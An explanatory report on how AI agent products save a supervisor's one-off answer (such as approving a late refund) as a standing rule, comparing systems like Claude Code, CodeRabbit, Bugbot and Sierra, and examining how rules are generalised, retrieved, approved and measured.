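# How one-off human rulings become standing policy for AI agents

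## What does it mean for a one-off ruling to become standing policy?

Companies now use AI agents to answer customers, pay refunds and change code, which clerks, support staff and programmers used to do. When an agent meets a question that it can't or isn't allowed to settle alone, it often stops and asks a person. Many of these systems save the answer, usually in more general words, and the agent follows the saved version in later cases that no person sees. An answer about one customer has then become policy for all of them, and the person who gave it may not know.

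### Agents, and why they stop to ask

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads and writes text) that pursues goals by using tools, such as a payment system or an email account, "in a bounded loop", as Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these systems, puts it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example of an expense claim, the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent does not have the figure for the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive.

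That pause is an escalation, in which the agent hands a question or decision to a person because it can't settle it alone or isn't allowed to. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends a trigger for each case. An agent should escalate when it has failed too many times, and when an action carries high risk, such as "authorizing large refunds".

In practice, agents also stop for more ordinary reasons. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts the reasons Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped work, using 500,000 completed turns. The agent asked the user to choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to approve an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The percentages are rough because a model did the sorting. Still, in about six stops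 out of ten the agent asked a person to choose, clarify or approve, and the answers to those requests look worth keeping for next time.

### How a saved sentence changes what an agent does

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and these normally don't change while an agent works. The text the model receives, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools, changes from case to case. A new session starts with the same weights but without yesterday's conversation, so a supervisor's answer from yesterday has no effect unless software adds it to the new session's text.

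Software does this by keeping such answers in a rule store, which may be a database, a file or a knowledge base, and searching it. This search, called retrieval, picks which stored entries the agent sees in a given case. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a common way to build it. The software converts each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software retrieves only the most relevant entries. It should therefore retrieve a note about late returns when a customer asks about a late return, but not when one asks about shoe sizes.

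In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) tested whether corrections made while an agent worked on one company's affairs carried over to tasks about a different company. Across 71 scenarios, the agent's average compliance was 10% with nothing added to its text and 55% with raw excerpts from the earlier sessions. Short rules compiled from the corrections, and delivered at the point where they applied, raised it to 95% without changing the agent's weights. The same team built the benchmark and the winning system, so 95% is probably too high. *TellOnce* (2026), which tested coding agents, reports a smaller rise in compliance with applicable preferences, from 31.6% to 70.1%, and part of that came from automatic checks during the work. The full set of rules in plain language reached only 55.0%, though that is still a large gain for a few sentences in a file.

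Some saved answers take effect without involving the model. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the program around the model enforces permissions, regardless of what the model has read. The program compares each action with a list and allows those that match.

### The refund on day 33

For example, an online shop might accept returns within 30 days. On day 33, a customer writes that a kettle has stopped working and asks for a refund. The support agent has no authority to make exceptions and asks a supervisor whether to refund a defective item on day 33. The supervisor says yes.

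A ruling is a person's answer, correction or approval in the one case put to them. A standing rule is a stored instruction, permission or knowledge entry that is made from a ruling and governs later cases without a person being asked again. But quite different standing rules can fit the same ruling.

| Possible standing rule | Defective kettle, day 33 | Defective toaster, day 60 | Working lamp, day 33 |
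|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: refund defective items up to three days late | Refund | No refund | No refund |
| Middle: refund defective items even after the window closes | Refund | Refund | No refund |
| Broad: refund late returns when the customer asks | Refund | Refund | Refund |

The toaster is the hard case. Under the narrow rule, the agent falls back on the 30-day window and either refuses or asks again. Under the middle and broad rules, it pays without telling a supervisor. The supervisor's "yes" does not settle which of these is right. The supervisor may have agreed because the customer was only three days late, or because the item was faulty, regardless of the date.

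A standing rule has to decide every case, but a one-off ruling gives the answer to only one. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni and Shahid, 2026) examines a closely related problem with rules about when an assistant may reuse something it remembers. For example, if someone buys a desk for a temporary workspace, may the assistant use that purchase to suggest a matching shelf, or furniture for a new home? The paper's rule editor allows six rules for such a one-off choice. When a user saves one, a preview shows one use that the rule permits and one that it blocks. The rule under study has 39 possible previews. None of them identifies the rule, and on average 3.2 of the six remain possible. Three well-chosen yes-or-no tests are enough to tell all six apart. Telling the refund rules apart takes two tests, the toaster and the lamp, and the supervisor saw neither.

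### Four changes

Four things have to happen before the yes about the kettle governs the toaster.

For a one-off ruling to become standing policy, the system has to save it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) for work that people and agents share, describes what happens otherwise. An employee asks the company's question-answering bot whether parental leave treats adoption like a biological birth. The bot doesn't know, so someone in HR replies by email, and three weeks later another employee asks the same thing. Under the proposed remedy, the HR partner picks "yes-same" from a short list, which takes thirty seconds, and the bot's software writes the answer into its knowledge base.

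A saved ruling is only a record until someone or something widens it beyond its original case. The HR partner answered a question about one employee, but the saved entry covers every adoption. The widening can be modest and explicit. When Claude Code requests permission to run "npm test", which runs a project's tests, one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any further text, and the permission holds in future sessions anywhere in that code repository.

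Next, the agent applies the result without asking again. This is the change that saves labour, because a person no longer has to decide each case. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permissions for agents, points out that once a user of a command-line agent broadens an approval pattern, every matching command passes without a further check.

The last change is that nobody sets an end. The supervisor's approval was used up when the shop refunded the kettle, but the rule has no end unless somebody adds one, and the tools do not always support that. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes a language for writing permissions but notes that the language cannot express a limit such as "allow for today". A standing rule can have an expiry, which is a date or condition after which it stops applying unless someone or something renews it. A rule with an expiry is still a standing rule, but a far less lasting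 one.

### What it resembles

Many agent instructions began as ordinary policy. OpenAI's guide advises builders to convert existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents into instructions for the agent. An instruction that began this way may sit in the same file as a one-off ruling that became a standing rule, and match it word for word, but the two came about differently. Whoever wrote the shop's returns policy knew that it would apply to every customer and had a chance to consider cases like a toaster returned on day 60.

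Retraining on human feedback also turns people's judgements into future behaviour, but developers collect those judgements from many people and use them to adjust the model's weights. Anthropic uses training in a similar way when it puts its models in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause. The resulting habit is present wherever the model is used, and nobody can delete a single judgement from the weights. The supervisor's rule, by contrast, is a sentence in one shop's rule store that someone can quickly delete. It also takes much less effort to make, since one person has to decide only once, possibly in a hurry.

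Ordinary memory holds facts such as the date of a meeting or a user's preference for dark mode. Vahdat and Vaezipoor treat this as a separate job from learning how to act, and their results give some support. Two memory systems built for facts scored 12% and 15% on their benchmark, barely above the 10% scored with no memory, although other settings might have raised those scores. But a plain fact can also determine how an agent should act, as "The shop counts the 30 days from delivery" could in the kettle case. A better way to tell a ruling from ordinary memory is to check whether the entry rests on somebody's authority. "Refund these" has force only because a person with the power to grant a refund once granted one, whereas the delivery fact is true or false whoever saved it.

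### Two borderline cases

Claude Code lets a user approve file edits for the rest of a session. It then keeps the approval, applies it to edits the user has not yet seen, and stops asking. The approval lapses when the session ends, so the first three changes have happened but the fourth has not. This makes the approval a short-lived standing rule rather than standing policy. Users give permission to run tests in a very similar dialog, but Claude Code saves that permission in a settings file, where it may outlast their time on the project.

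The other hard case is a saved answer that a person still checks at every use. Sierra's *Expert Answers*, a product for customer-service teams, drafts knowledge articles from cases that human representatives have resolved. The company's AI agent uses the articles to answer customers, and human representatives get the same knowledge through a companion product. A representative who reads the article about late returns can notice that the toaster is on day 60 and decide differently. The article is therefore reference material for the representative, while the same text is a standing rule for the AI agent. Whether an entry counts as standing policy depends on how it is used and can't be determined from its wording.

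It also depends on the person checking each time. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and a representative who pastes in the suggested reply all day without reading it has made the third change by hand.

### What the supervisor thought they were deciding

Agents escalate cases so that a person decides what the agent should not settle alone. The supervisor who said yes was deciding about one kettle. Nobody asked what a rule for all late returns would cost over a year, whether customers would learn to exploit it, or whether this supervisor had the authority to set it. If the shop gets twenty such returns a week, then after a year about a thousand refunds trace back to a human approval, although the supervisor looked at only one of them. The practice is therefore a matter of oversight as well as accuracy, because even when the rule is right,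 decisions are attributed to a person who never considered them.

The gap can open even when nobody asks for a ruling. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, a deployed agent for on-call technical support. Vigil follows conversations between customers and human analysts and revises its knowledge base using the problems the analysts solve, although the analyst is just answering a ticket. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in how systems handle consent. They treat it as a "one-shot event" for a stated purpose, but agents work through long chains of steps and involve other agents, so consent without a clear scope can "propagate indefinitely" to parties the person never meant to authorise.

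In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent in four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. For each area, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it every time. These people knew they were making policy, and they mostly chose to keep deciding case by case. That gives little reason to assume that the supervisor, who never got the choice, would have been keener to set a standing rule.

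Some systems tell people when a ruling will become a rule, which is a real improvement. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the option would allow, and the data agent that Xu and colleagues describe prompts the user before it saves a correction. But people who know that a rule exists may still misjudge what it covers. In a pilot by Tonni and Shahid, 20 adults chose a rule for the desk purchase, saw a two-example preview, and then predicted what the rule would do in two new situations. Ten got at least one wrong or were unsure. The participants were friends and classmates of the researchers and typically finished in 41 seconds, so the result is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. Still, some expected their rule to allow a use that it blocks, and others expected it to block a use that it allows.

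Asking a person every time isn't a safe baseline either. Yan's participants kept most decisions for themselves, and when the agent then asked to do things outside its assigned task, they approved 133 of the 199 requests.

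## Which deployed systems keep human answers, and what do they gain?

Some customer-support platforms, code-review tools and coding agents now save human answers and reuse them. They differ most in what a person has to do before an answer becomes a standing rule. Sometimes the software asks whether to save the answer, and sometimes closing a support ticket is enough. The makers report that agents with saved answers work faster and succeed more often. Their best measurement is a controlled test on working programmers. None of the makers reports how many saved answers were correct, or how many were still correct a few months later.

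### Customer support and company knowledge

Sierra says its Expert Answers product drafts knowledge articles based on how human representatives resolve customer issues. When the AI agent meets a question that its knowledge doesn't cover, it passes the conversation to a representative, who resolves it. Expert Answers then drafts an article based on how representatives handled similar issues. Once the care team approves and publishes the article, the agent uses it in later conversations. The process can also start from a topic. For example, if Sierra's analysis tool finds that a billing change is confusing customers, Expert Answers drafts an article based on how representatives dealt with it.

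Basing articles on several cases should give a company some protection against one odd decision, but Sierra gives no minimum number of cases. Sierra also says each draft "can be approved" before publication, which leaves unclear whether a company may skip that step. One large retailer used the drafts to update its public help centre as well as its agent, so an answer to one customer's problem could become advice to everyone who read the site.

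Tiledesk's *Self-Learning AI Agent* describes a similar cycle with no approval step. When a human operator closes a request, a script automatically removes the bot and system messages, leaving what the customer and the operator wrote. A language model then checks whether the operator found a solution and whether it was "generic enough to be useful for other users". If so, the model writes a title and a summary without sensitive data. The software searches the knowledge base for an existing answer and, if it finds none, adds the title as a question and the summary as its answer.

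The model makes the judgements that a supervisor or an editor might otherwise make. Tiledesk prompts it to exclude solutions that concern a user's personal account, which would keep out many one-off favours. The model might keep or exclude the refund on day 33, since it concerned one customer's order but sounds useful to anyone with a broken kettle. If an operator gives a new answer to a question that the knowledge base already covers, the software's search for duplicates may lead it to discard the new answer and keep the old one.

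bbvch-ai's *Company Knowledge Agent*, a Swiss product, answers questions from a company's documents. If an automatic check finds that the documents don't contain enough to answer, the agent asks the user whether it may consult an expert. A second agent then posts the question to a person on Slack or Teams, passes the reply back, and stores it in what the company calls organisation memory. The next time the question comes up, the agent can answer it directly. The user's consent covers contacting a colleague. As bbvch-ai describes the process, the software asks neither the user nor the expert whether it should keep the reply, so an expert who types a quick answer between meetings may not realise that later users will get it too.

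How often the agent asks depends on how an administrator sets the check. The agent guesses if the check is too lenient and bothers experts with trivial questions if it is too strict. With the check off, the agent almost never asks.

OpenAI's in-house data agent asks before it saves a correction. The agent searches a data platform with more than 3,500 internal users and about 70,000 datasets, many of them confusingly similar. Xu and colleagues describe an analytics experiment that the agent could isolate only by matching an exact piece of text in the experiment's configuration. The agent could not have worked out which text to use from the rest of the data, so a saved note was the only practical way to get the filter right every time.

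Users can save such notes for themselves or to a global memory. Xu and colleagues don't mention a second person who checks the global notes. Such a check matters little for the experiment filter, which is right or wrong for everybody, but it matters more for a correction like "leave out logged-out users", which could be one team's convention and would give another team the wrong total.

### Code review

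Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues examine before someone merges it into the main code. Review tools also comment on pull requests, and developers often reply that their team does things differently. These replies are rulings, and a busy team produces many of them.

CodeRabbit's *Learnings* describes how its code-review tool keeps developers' answers. When a developer objects to a comment, the tool may turn the objection into a "learning", a sentence that it adds to its instructions for later reviews, and it reports this in a collapsible part of its reply. By default, a review of a public repository uses only that repository's learnings, but a review of a private repository uses those of the whole organisation. CodeRabbit warns that sharing learnings across an organisation can bring advice about Python error handling into reviews of React, a toolkit for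 building web pages, and it recommends that companies with varied code limit learnings to their own repository.

In CodeRabbit's cloud version, a learning from an open pull request applies only there until someone merges the pull request. If the team closes it without merging, the learning never spreads, which helps keep conventions from abandoned work out of other reviews. CodeRabbit also tells users to consider whether a correction is a pattern or a one-off, and to resolve the comment without creating a learning if, for example, the code looks strange only because a migration is under way. The developer has to decide which it is while trying to finish a pull request.

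Bugbot, a competing tool from Cursor, relies less on any single answer. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, lists three signals it collects: reactions to its comments, replies to them, and human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. Bugbot turns these signals into candidate rules, which it tests against incoming pull requests. It activates a candidate that accumulates enough favourable signals, and it can disable an active rule that later draws consistently negative ones. Cursor announced the feature in April 2026 in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*.

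A single developer can also create a rule. According to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation, anyone who writes "@cursor remember" and a fact on a pull request creates a learned rule for future reviews. The rule covers the whole repository unless somebody restricts it to certain files. Cursor doesn't say whether the rule must first pass the candidate stage.

Zhao reports that more than 110,000 repositories had turned learning on and that the software had generated more than 44,000 rules. Each rule belongs to one repository, so if these rounded figures are close to the actual counts, at least 60% of the repositories with learning on had no learned rule. Those repositories may have had little activity, or the software may set a high bar for making a rule.

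### Permissions

Claude Code saves permission to act, while the products above save knowledge or preferences. Answering "Yes, and don't ask again" can save a rule such as "npm test *". When a user gives that answer to a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Each part can then run without a prompt in other combinations.

These rules may now apply more widely than they used to. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described their scope as "permanently per project directory and command". Anthropic's current documentation describes them as covering the whole repository, including sessions that start in subfolders or separate working copies. If the program changed along with the documentation, the same answer from a user now creates a broader rule than it did in May.

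Companies can limit what their developers save. Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid an action, then the rules that require it to ask first, and then the rules that allow the action, so even a very specific saved permission can't override a prohibition. The makers of the support products above don't describe a comparable ranking, so the agent may receive a saved article and an official policy with nothing to show which takes priority.

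### Who approves a rule, and how long it lasts

In this comparison, "not stated" means that the maker's description gives no answer. The product may still have the feature.

| System | Who can create a rule | Who approves it | Default scope | Provenance | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's Expert Answers | Software, from cases that representatives resolved | The care team can approve drafts | The company's AI agent and its representatives | Not stated | Not stated |
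| Tiledesk's self-learning flow | Software, when an operator closes a request | Nobody; a model screens the answer | The knowledge base chosen at setup | The flow passes on only a title and a summary | Not stated |
| bbvch-ai's knowledge agent | Software, from an expert's reply | Not stated | Agents that read the same organisation memory | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's data agent | Users, often at the agent's suggestion | The user who saves it | Personal or global; default not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
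| CodeRabbit's learnings | People who comment on pull requests or issues; the review software | Nobody by default; administrators if the company sets a delay | The organisation for private repositories, one repository for public ones | Author, repository, pull request, file and dates | No date; the maker advises a quarterly review |
| Cursor's Bugbot | Software, from feedback; people who write "@cursor remember" | No human step described; feedback promotes candidates | One repository | Not stated | No date; the software can disable rules |
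| Anthropic's Claude Code | The user who answers the prompt | The same user | One repository for commands, one session for file edits | The settings file that holds the rule; author and date not stated | None for commands; end of session for file edits |

CodeRabbit keeps the fullest record. An administrator can look up who created a learning, when and in which repository they created it, how often the software has used it, and when it last did. If the author still works at the company, the administrator can ask them what they meant.

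Some users of the other products want the same. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a customer says their team keeps its official review rules in files, where colleagues review every change. Bugbot's learned rules sit in a separate dashboard and can duplicate or contradict the official ones. The customer asks for each rule to link to the comments that produced it, and for a mode in which no rule takes effect until a person approves it. This is one request, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a team can be happy for a tool to propose rules and still object to the tool adopting them without approval.

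The existing control is coarser. According to a reply in another forum thread, *BugBot's Learned Rules disapeared?*, an administrator has to switch learning on for an organisation's repositories, and so accepts the rule-making process before seeing any of the rules it produces.

### Approval by default and by silence

By default, CodeRabbit's approval delay is zero, so a learning from a developer's comment needs no approval. In June, CodeRabbit (2026) began letting companies set a delay of 1 to 30 days, during which administrators can approve or reject each new learning. If nobody acts before the deadline, the software approves it.

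Suppose a company sets the approval delay to seven days, and its only administrator goes on holiday for two weeks. On the first day, a developer comments that the team doesn't want warnings about missing tests. A week later the learning is approved automatically, while the administrator is still away and hasn't read it.

This design is defensible because administrators have other work. If they had to approve every learning, many useful ones would sit in the queue while the tool kept making comments that developers had already rejected. The stakes are also fairly low, because a programmer can ignore a bad review comment. The argument is weaker for learnings that suppress comments, because developers can't notice a warning that the tool no longer gives. It fails for an agent that pays refunds, because the agent would spend money based on a rule nobody had read.

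An administrator's silence is also ambiguous, since they may have read the learning and agreed with it or never opened the page. The fields that CodeRabbit lists for a stored learning include its author and dates but no approver, so a colleague who finds the entry a year later may be unable to tell which happened. Rejecting any learning that hasn't been approved by the deadline would avoid this problem, but teams would lose good learnings whenever administrators were busy. That loss may well be too great for code style, but it seems clearly worth accepting for refunds.

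The delay also doesn't apply to some learnings. CodeRabbit's review software can infer a learning without instruction from a developer. It applies that learning to the current pull request immediately and makes it available to other pull requests once someone merges the current one, without waiting for an administrator. The person who merges is deciding whether the code is good enough, but merging also releases the learning, which that person may not have seen. Tiledesk's operators are in a similar position when they close a request to clear their queue.

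OpenAI's data agent and Claude Code avoid this confusion because both ask the user directly whether to save a ruling. But that user is usually the person who made the ruling, often in the middle of a task, and is poorly placed to notice what is unusual about the case. A second reviewer would help most with rules that apply to other people, but the makers' descriptions of these two products don't mention one.

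### What the makers measured

Xu and colleagues illustrate the value of memory with one question, about how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the last 30 days. The agent answered in 1 minute and 22 seconds with memory but was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds without it, so memory made it at least 16 times as fast. They attribute the difference to the agent using its memory to find the correct tables.

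That explanation is plausible, since finding the right table among 70,000 is slow and a note can remove nearly all of that work. But this is a single question the makers chose to show, and they don't give the typical saving. The agent can also save things it discovers by itself, so the example doesn't isolate the value of human corrections.

Sierra reports a trial at a digital health company, which published articles from Expert Answers and tested them on part of its traffic. Resolution rates rose 4%, and the company then extended the articles to all its traffic. The trial is better evidence than a single query because it involved real customers, but Sierra omits the starting rate, the number of conversations and the length of the trial. It is also unclear whether the rise was 4% of the starting rate or four percentage points. From a starting rate of 60%, the first would give 62.4% and the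 second 64%.

Sierra also says that the gain took "no additional work from the care team", but somebody still had to publish the articles, and presumably read them first. At a premium retailer, one generated article became one of the agent's five most-referenced sources during a holiday season when websites and promotions kept changing. Such heavy use is good evidence that the article met a need, but it also means that a mistake in the article would have reached many customers.

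The strongest evidence comes from GitHub, which ran A/B tests of a memory feature for its Copilot coding tools. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory, compared with 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on comments from Copilot's review tool rose from 75% to 77% with memory. GitHub gives a probability below 0.00001 that differences this large would arise by chance.

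GitHub also tested the review tool on past work. It had agents build up a store of memories from older tasks, then ran the tool on later pull requests. Precision, the share of the tool's findings that are right, rose by 3%, and recall, the share of real problems it finds, rose by 4%. These gains are modest, but GitHub had deliberately made the memories worse than usual by taking a large share of them from branches that developers had abandoned.

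Copilot Memory is only partly comparable to saved human rulings, though, because its agents write most entries by observing code. In GitHub's example, the review tool detects that an experienced developer has updated a version number in three places and records that the three must match. The entry cites the relevant lines of code, which an agent checks before relying on it. A supervisor's approval of a refund has no such lines to check. GitHub's result is therefore good evidence that memory helps coding agents, but weaker evidence that saved rulings help customer support agents.

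Cursor's best-known figure for Bugbot is the share of reported bugs that developers have resolved by the time they merge the code. It rose from 52% in July 2025, when Bugbot left its trial phase, to 78% by April 2026. Zhao credits the whole rise to experiments that Cursor's own staff ran on the tool and presents learned rules as the next step, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of those rules. Cursor shows customers how often developers accept findings that involve each rule, so it could probably publish a comparison of results with and without learned rules.

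### Success rates and correct answers

A shop that chooses rules by resolution rate can pick the wrong one. Of the three rules it could have drawn from the refund on day 33, the narrow one leaves the agent to refuse the toaster on day 60 or ask a supervisor, and either may count as a failure to resolve the conversation. The broad one refunds every customer who asks, which leaves them satisfied. The shop would therefore pick the broad rule, though it is the one its supervisor was least likely to have meant.

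Measures of acceptance have a related weakness, because developers sometimes accept code with faults they haven't noticed. GitHub's merge rate is still some evidence of quality, since a developer who merges a pull request has at least looked at the work. If a team dislikes warnings about missing tests, a rule that removes those warnings will probably improve feedback scores whether or not the tests were needed. Zhao's resolution rate has the same limit, since a language model judged only whether developers had addressed each comment before merging.

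The timings for OpenAI's data agent measure only speed. A saved note that pointed to the wrong table would make the agent just as fast, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether the quick answer was correct. They continuously test the agent against questions with known answers, but they don't publish the scores.

None of the makers reports how many escalations the saved answers prevented, although this is the main benefit that the support products promise. bbvch-ai writes that its agent "gradually needs the human less often" but gives no figure. A fall in escalations would not show that the saved answers were right, because an agent stops asking about a subject once it has saved an answer, whether right or wrong.

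A company could easily check its saved answers by drawing a hundred at random and asking the people with authority over each subject whether they would still give that answer. This would give an error rate, and repeating the check three months later would give some idea of how fast the rate grows. Sierra and GitHub have the best evidence of gains, but neither publishes anything like this.

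## How is an answer about one case turned into an instruction for many?

A language model usually writes the instruction. It reads the conversation in which a person answered or corrected the agent, removes details that seem specific to that case, and phrases the rest as a rule. Other software then controls when the agent receives the rule. The rule's scope is a guess about which cases the person meant the answer to cover, and the later steps make the agent more likely to act on that guess, whether or not it is right.

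Suppose the online shop uses Decision Context, the system Vahdat and Vaezipoor built and describe in their paper of the same name. The support agent drafts a refusal for the kettle returned on day 33, and the supervisor replies, "Actually, refund this one, it's faulty."

### Recognising a correction

The software first has to detect that the supervisor is correcting the agent. Decision Context classifies each message as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. It searches for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", and uses a language model when those words aren't enough to classify the message. Whether a ruling becomes a rule can therefore depend on how the agent put the question. The supervisor's reply would probably be flagged as a correction because it contains "actually". If the agent had instead asked whether to refund the kettle and the supervisor had said yes, the software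 might have counted the reply as an acceptance and made no rule from it.

Keyword searches miss some lasting corrections. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a user who adds, "Oh, and include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts", which sounds like a passing remark. The opposite mistake is to save something the person meant only for today. The system in *TellOnce* first checks each message on its own and treats doubtful ones as possible corrections. It then reads the recent conversation and decides whether the request should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no rule, while the same request "in this project" creates a rule for the project. If the system can't tell how broadly a request applies, it saves nothing. It would probably treat the supervisor's "this one" as temporary and save no rule about the kettle.

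In other systems, an event starts the process. LiveAgent's *AI self-learning loop*, a feature of a customer-support product, starts when a ticket closes with a particular tag. A model reads the whole ticket and compares the chatbot's first reply with the solution a human found. Decision Context also learns from the agent's failed tool calls, with no human involved. The model receives only the record of tool calls for this, because a model given the full conversation wrote rules about everything.

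People often need several messages to say what they want. The supervisor might add that the refund should go to the customer's card, and then that it should leave out the delivery charge. Decision Context groups corrections by conversation and by person, and closes a group when the person accepts the result. The three messages then produce a rule based on the result the supervisor accepted, and a colleague's corrections stay in a separate group.

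### Writing the rule

Next, a language model turns each group into a directive that begins with the word RULE. It labels the rule as format or content, specifies the point at which the rule should appear, and marks which parts of the conversation to ignore. For the kettle, it might write "RULE: Refund faulty items even after the return window closes." This is the middle rule from the earlier table, but the supervisor's words fit the narrow rule about items up to three days late equally well.

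Turning a ruling into a general rule means removing the details of the original case, because a rule that covered only that case would be nearly useless. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on memory for groups of agents, includes its prompt for this step. The model may store a rule only if somebody made an identifiable decision, evidence connects that decision to a better result, and the rule stays useful "after removing source-specific entities, values, answers, code, and wording".

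The first two conditions protect well against empty notes, but the third is riskier for human rulings. "Day 33" is a value from the source case, so a model following the prompt would remove it, even though the supervisor may have agreed only because the customer was three days late. The third condition also tests whether a rule is useful, and a broad rule is useful in more cases, but it doesn't test whether anyone with authority would approve the broad version.

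A model can generalize too broadly even when no human opinion is involved. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. After an agent had some experience with heating, its stored memory included advice that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary in tasks that change the state of a substance. Freezing water also changes its state, so an agent asked to freeze water may retrieve this advice and look for a lighter.

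### Price times quantity

LiveAgent gives a simpler example to show how well its rewriting works. A customer asks how much five items cost at $100 each, and a human answers "$500". The software saves "Price × Quantity" rather than "$500", which would be wrong for almost everyone else. LiveAgent says the formula works for any similar question, whatever the numbers.

But suppose the shop takes 10% off orders of ten or more.

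| Order at $100 each | Saved rule | Shop's actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | $500 | $500 |
| 20 items | $2,000 | $1,800 |

The human's answer was correct, and the saved rule reproduces it exactly. But the next customer wants 20 items, and the rule's quote is $200 too high because it leaves out the discount for larger orders. The model couldn't have learned about the discount from the first ticket, since the human had no reason to mention one that didn't apply. If the customer with the larger order had written first, the human would have answered "$1,800" and the model would have had to look for a different rule.

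LiveAgent's entries have a field for prerequisites, and "fewer than ten items" would fit there. But the model would need the shop's price list to fill it in, and LiveAgent describes a model that works from the ticket. If the second customer complained and a human corrected the quote, the software could update the entry, but a customer who pays the $2,000 or buys elsewhere won't file that complaint.

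The example is also odd because a current model can multiply five by 100 without help, so the saved rule adds nothing when it is right. When the shop has a discount, the rule could do harm because the chatbot might use it instead of checking the price list.

### Getting the rule to the agent in time

A rule about late refunds has to reach the agent before it refuses one. Decision Context's compiler chooses the rule's trigger by looking for the point in the original conversation where the rule would have prevented the mistake. In the kettle case, that is probably just after the agent looked up the order and saw the purchase date. The software links the rule to that point in its rule store.

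The store keeps each session as a chain of steps. Each step has two embeddings, one for the step itself and one for everything up to and including it. The second helps the software recognise a similar situation later. In the kettle case, the steps taken together show that the customer reports a fault and the order is past its window, which describes the situation much better than the result of the order lookup alone.

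To find relevant entries, the system combines two searches. One ranks entries by meaning, using embeddings. The other, a standard method called BM25, ranks them by shared words and gives rare words more weight. The system then adds up a score for each entry *n*:

RRF(*n*) = 1 / (*k* + *r*<sub>emb</sub>) + 1 / (*k* + *r*<sub>BM25</sub>), with *k* = 60

RRF stands for reciprocal rank fusion, and the two *r* terms are the entry's ranks in the two searches. Suppose a customer writes about a faulty toaster. The kettle rule ranks second by meaning and third by shared words, so it scores 1/62 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A note about toaster recipes ranks first by meaning but fortieth by shared words, so it scores 1/61 + 1/100, or about 0.026. The kettle rule scores higher because it ranks high in both searches. Without the constant 60, the recipe note would have scored higher, by 1.03 to 0.83, because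 a single first place would add much more to the score than a second or third place.

The formula uses ranks and ignores how well an entry matches the case. An entry that comes first in both searches scores 2/61 whether it fits the case perfectly or is only the least irrelevant one in the store. Unless the software also sets a minimum standard for relevance, the agent always gets an entry. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that superficially similar memories from tasks with a different structure led coding agents to make false assumptions.

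Search by meaning has the opposite problem with rules about format, which it misses even when they apply. "Include USD next to amounts" has nothing in common with a question about a particular company, so the search won't find it. Decision Context therefore inserts format rules at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code has a more exact trigger. A team can attach a rule to certain file paths, and the rule loads when the agent reads a matching file. This works well for code, but a shop's "faulty and slightly late" case has no file path to match.

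Finally, the software has to put the rule into the text that the model reads. Decision Context delivers the first rules as an invented exchange between a user and the assistant, placed before the real conversation. After tool calls, the software searches again using everything the agent has seen so far. It adds any newly triggered rule to the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request to the model. The kettle rule can then appear just after the order lookup, before the agent writes its reply. The invented exchange works partly because models give weight to users' messages, but the user in the new session never gave the instruction.

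### Testing whether corrections carry over

DC-Bench, the benchmark on which Vahdat and Vaezipoor's compiled rules scored 95%, has 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, a person corrects the agent while it works on a company called Acme, and the agent later gets a task about another company, Beta. Half the difficulty is knowing when a correction shouldn't carry over, and the nine categories include exceptions, limits on generalisation and precision of scope as well as plain recall.

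The agents chose their own tool calls, but the tools returned fixed results, so every version of the system faced the same evidence. Each scenario began with an empty rule store. GPT-4 scored each output against a list of three to eight weighted criteria, and simple programs checked facts such as whether the agent had called a forbidden source. Failing any of these checks set the score to zero. Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran each combination five times and averaged the scores.

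| What the agent received | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No memory | 10% |
| Raw excerpts from earlier sessions | 55% |
| Excerpts with notes on which actions people had corrected | 63% |
| Linked records of whole sessions | 70% |
| The same, plus rules from the agent's own tool failures | 82% |
| Compiled rules, delivered at their triggers | 95% |

The system did best where the correct message was hard to find. In the ten scenarios about persistence, which include stores with 50 and 100 corrections, raw excerpts scored 21% and compiled rules scored 100%. The compiled rules averaged 159 tokens (word fragments) per query, compared with 1,705 for the excerpts. Scores stayed between 93% and 97% across six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

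About 11 of the 40 points in the rise from 55% to 95% come from ten scenarios that test what the agent learns from its own tool failures rather than from human rulings. The score on those scenarios rose from 10% to 90%.

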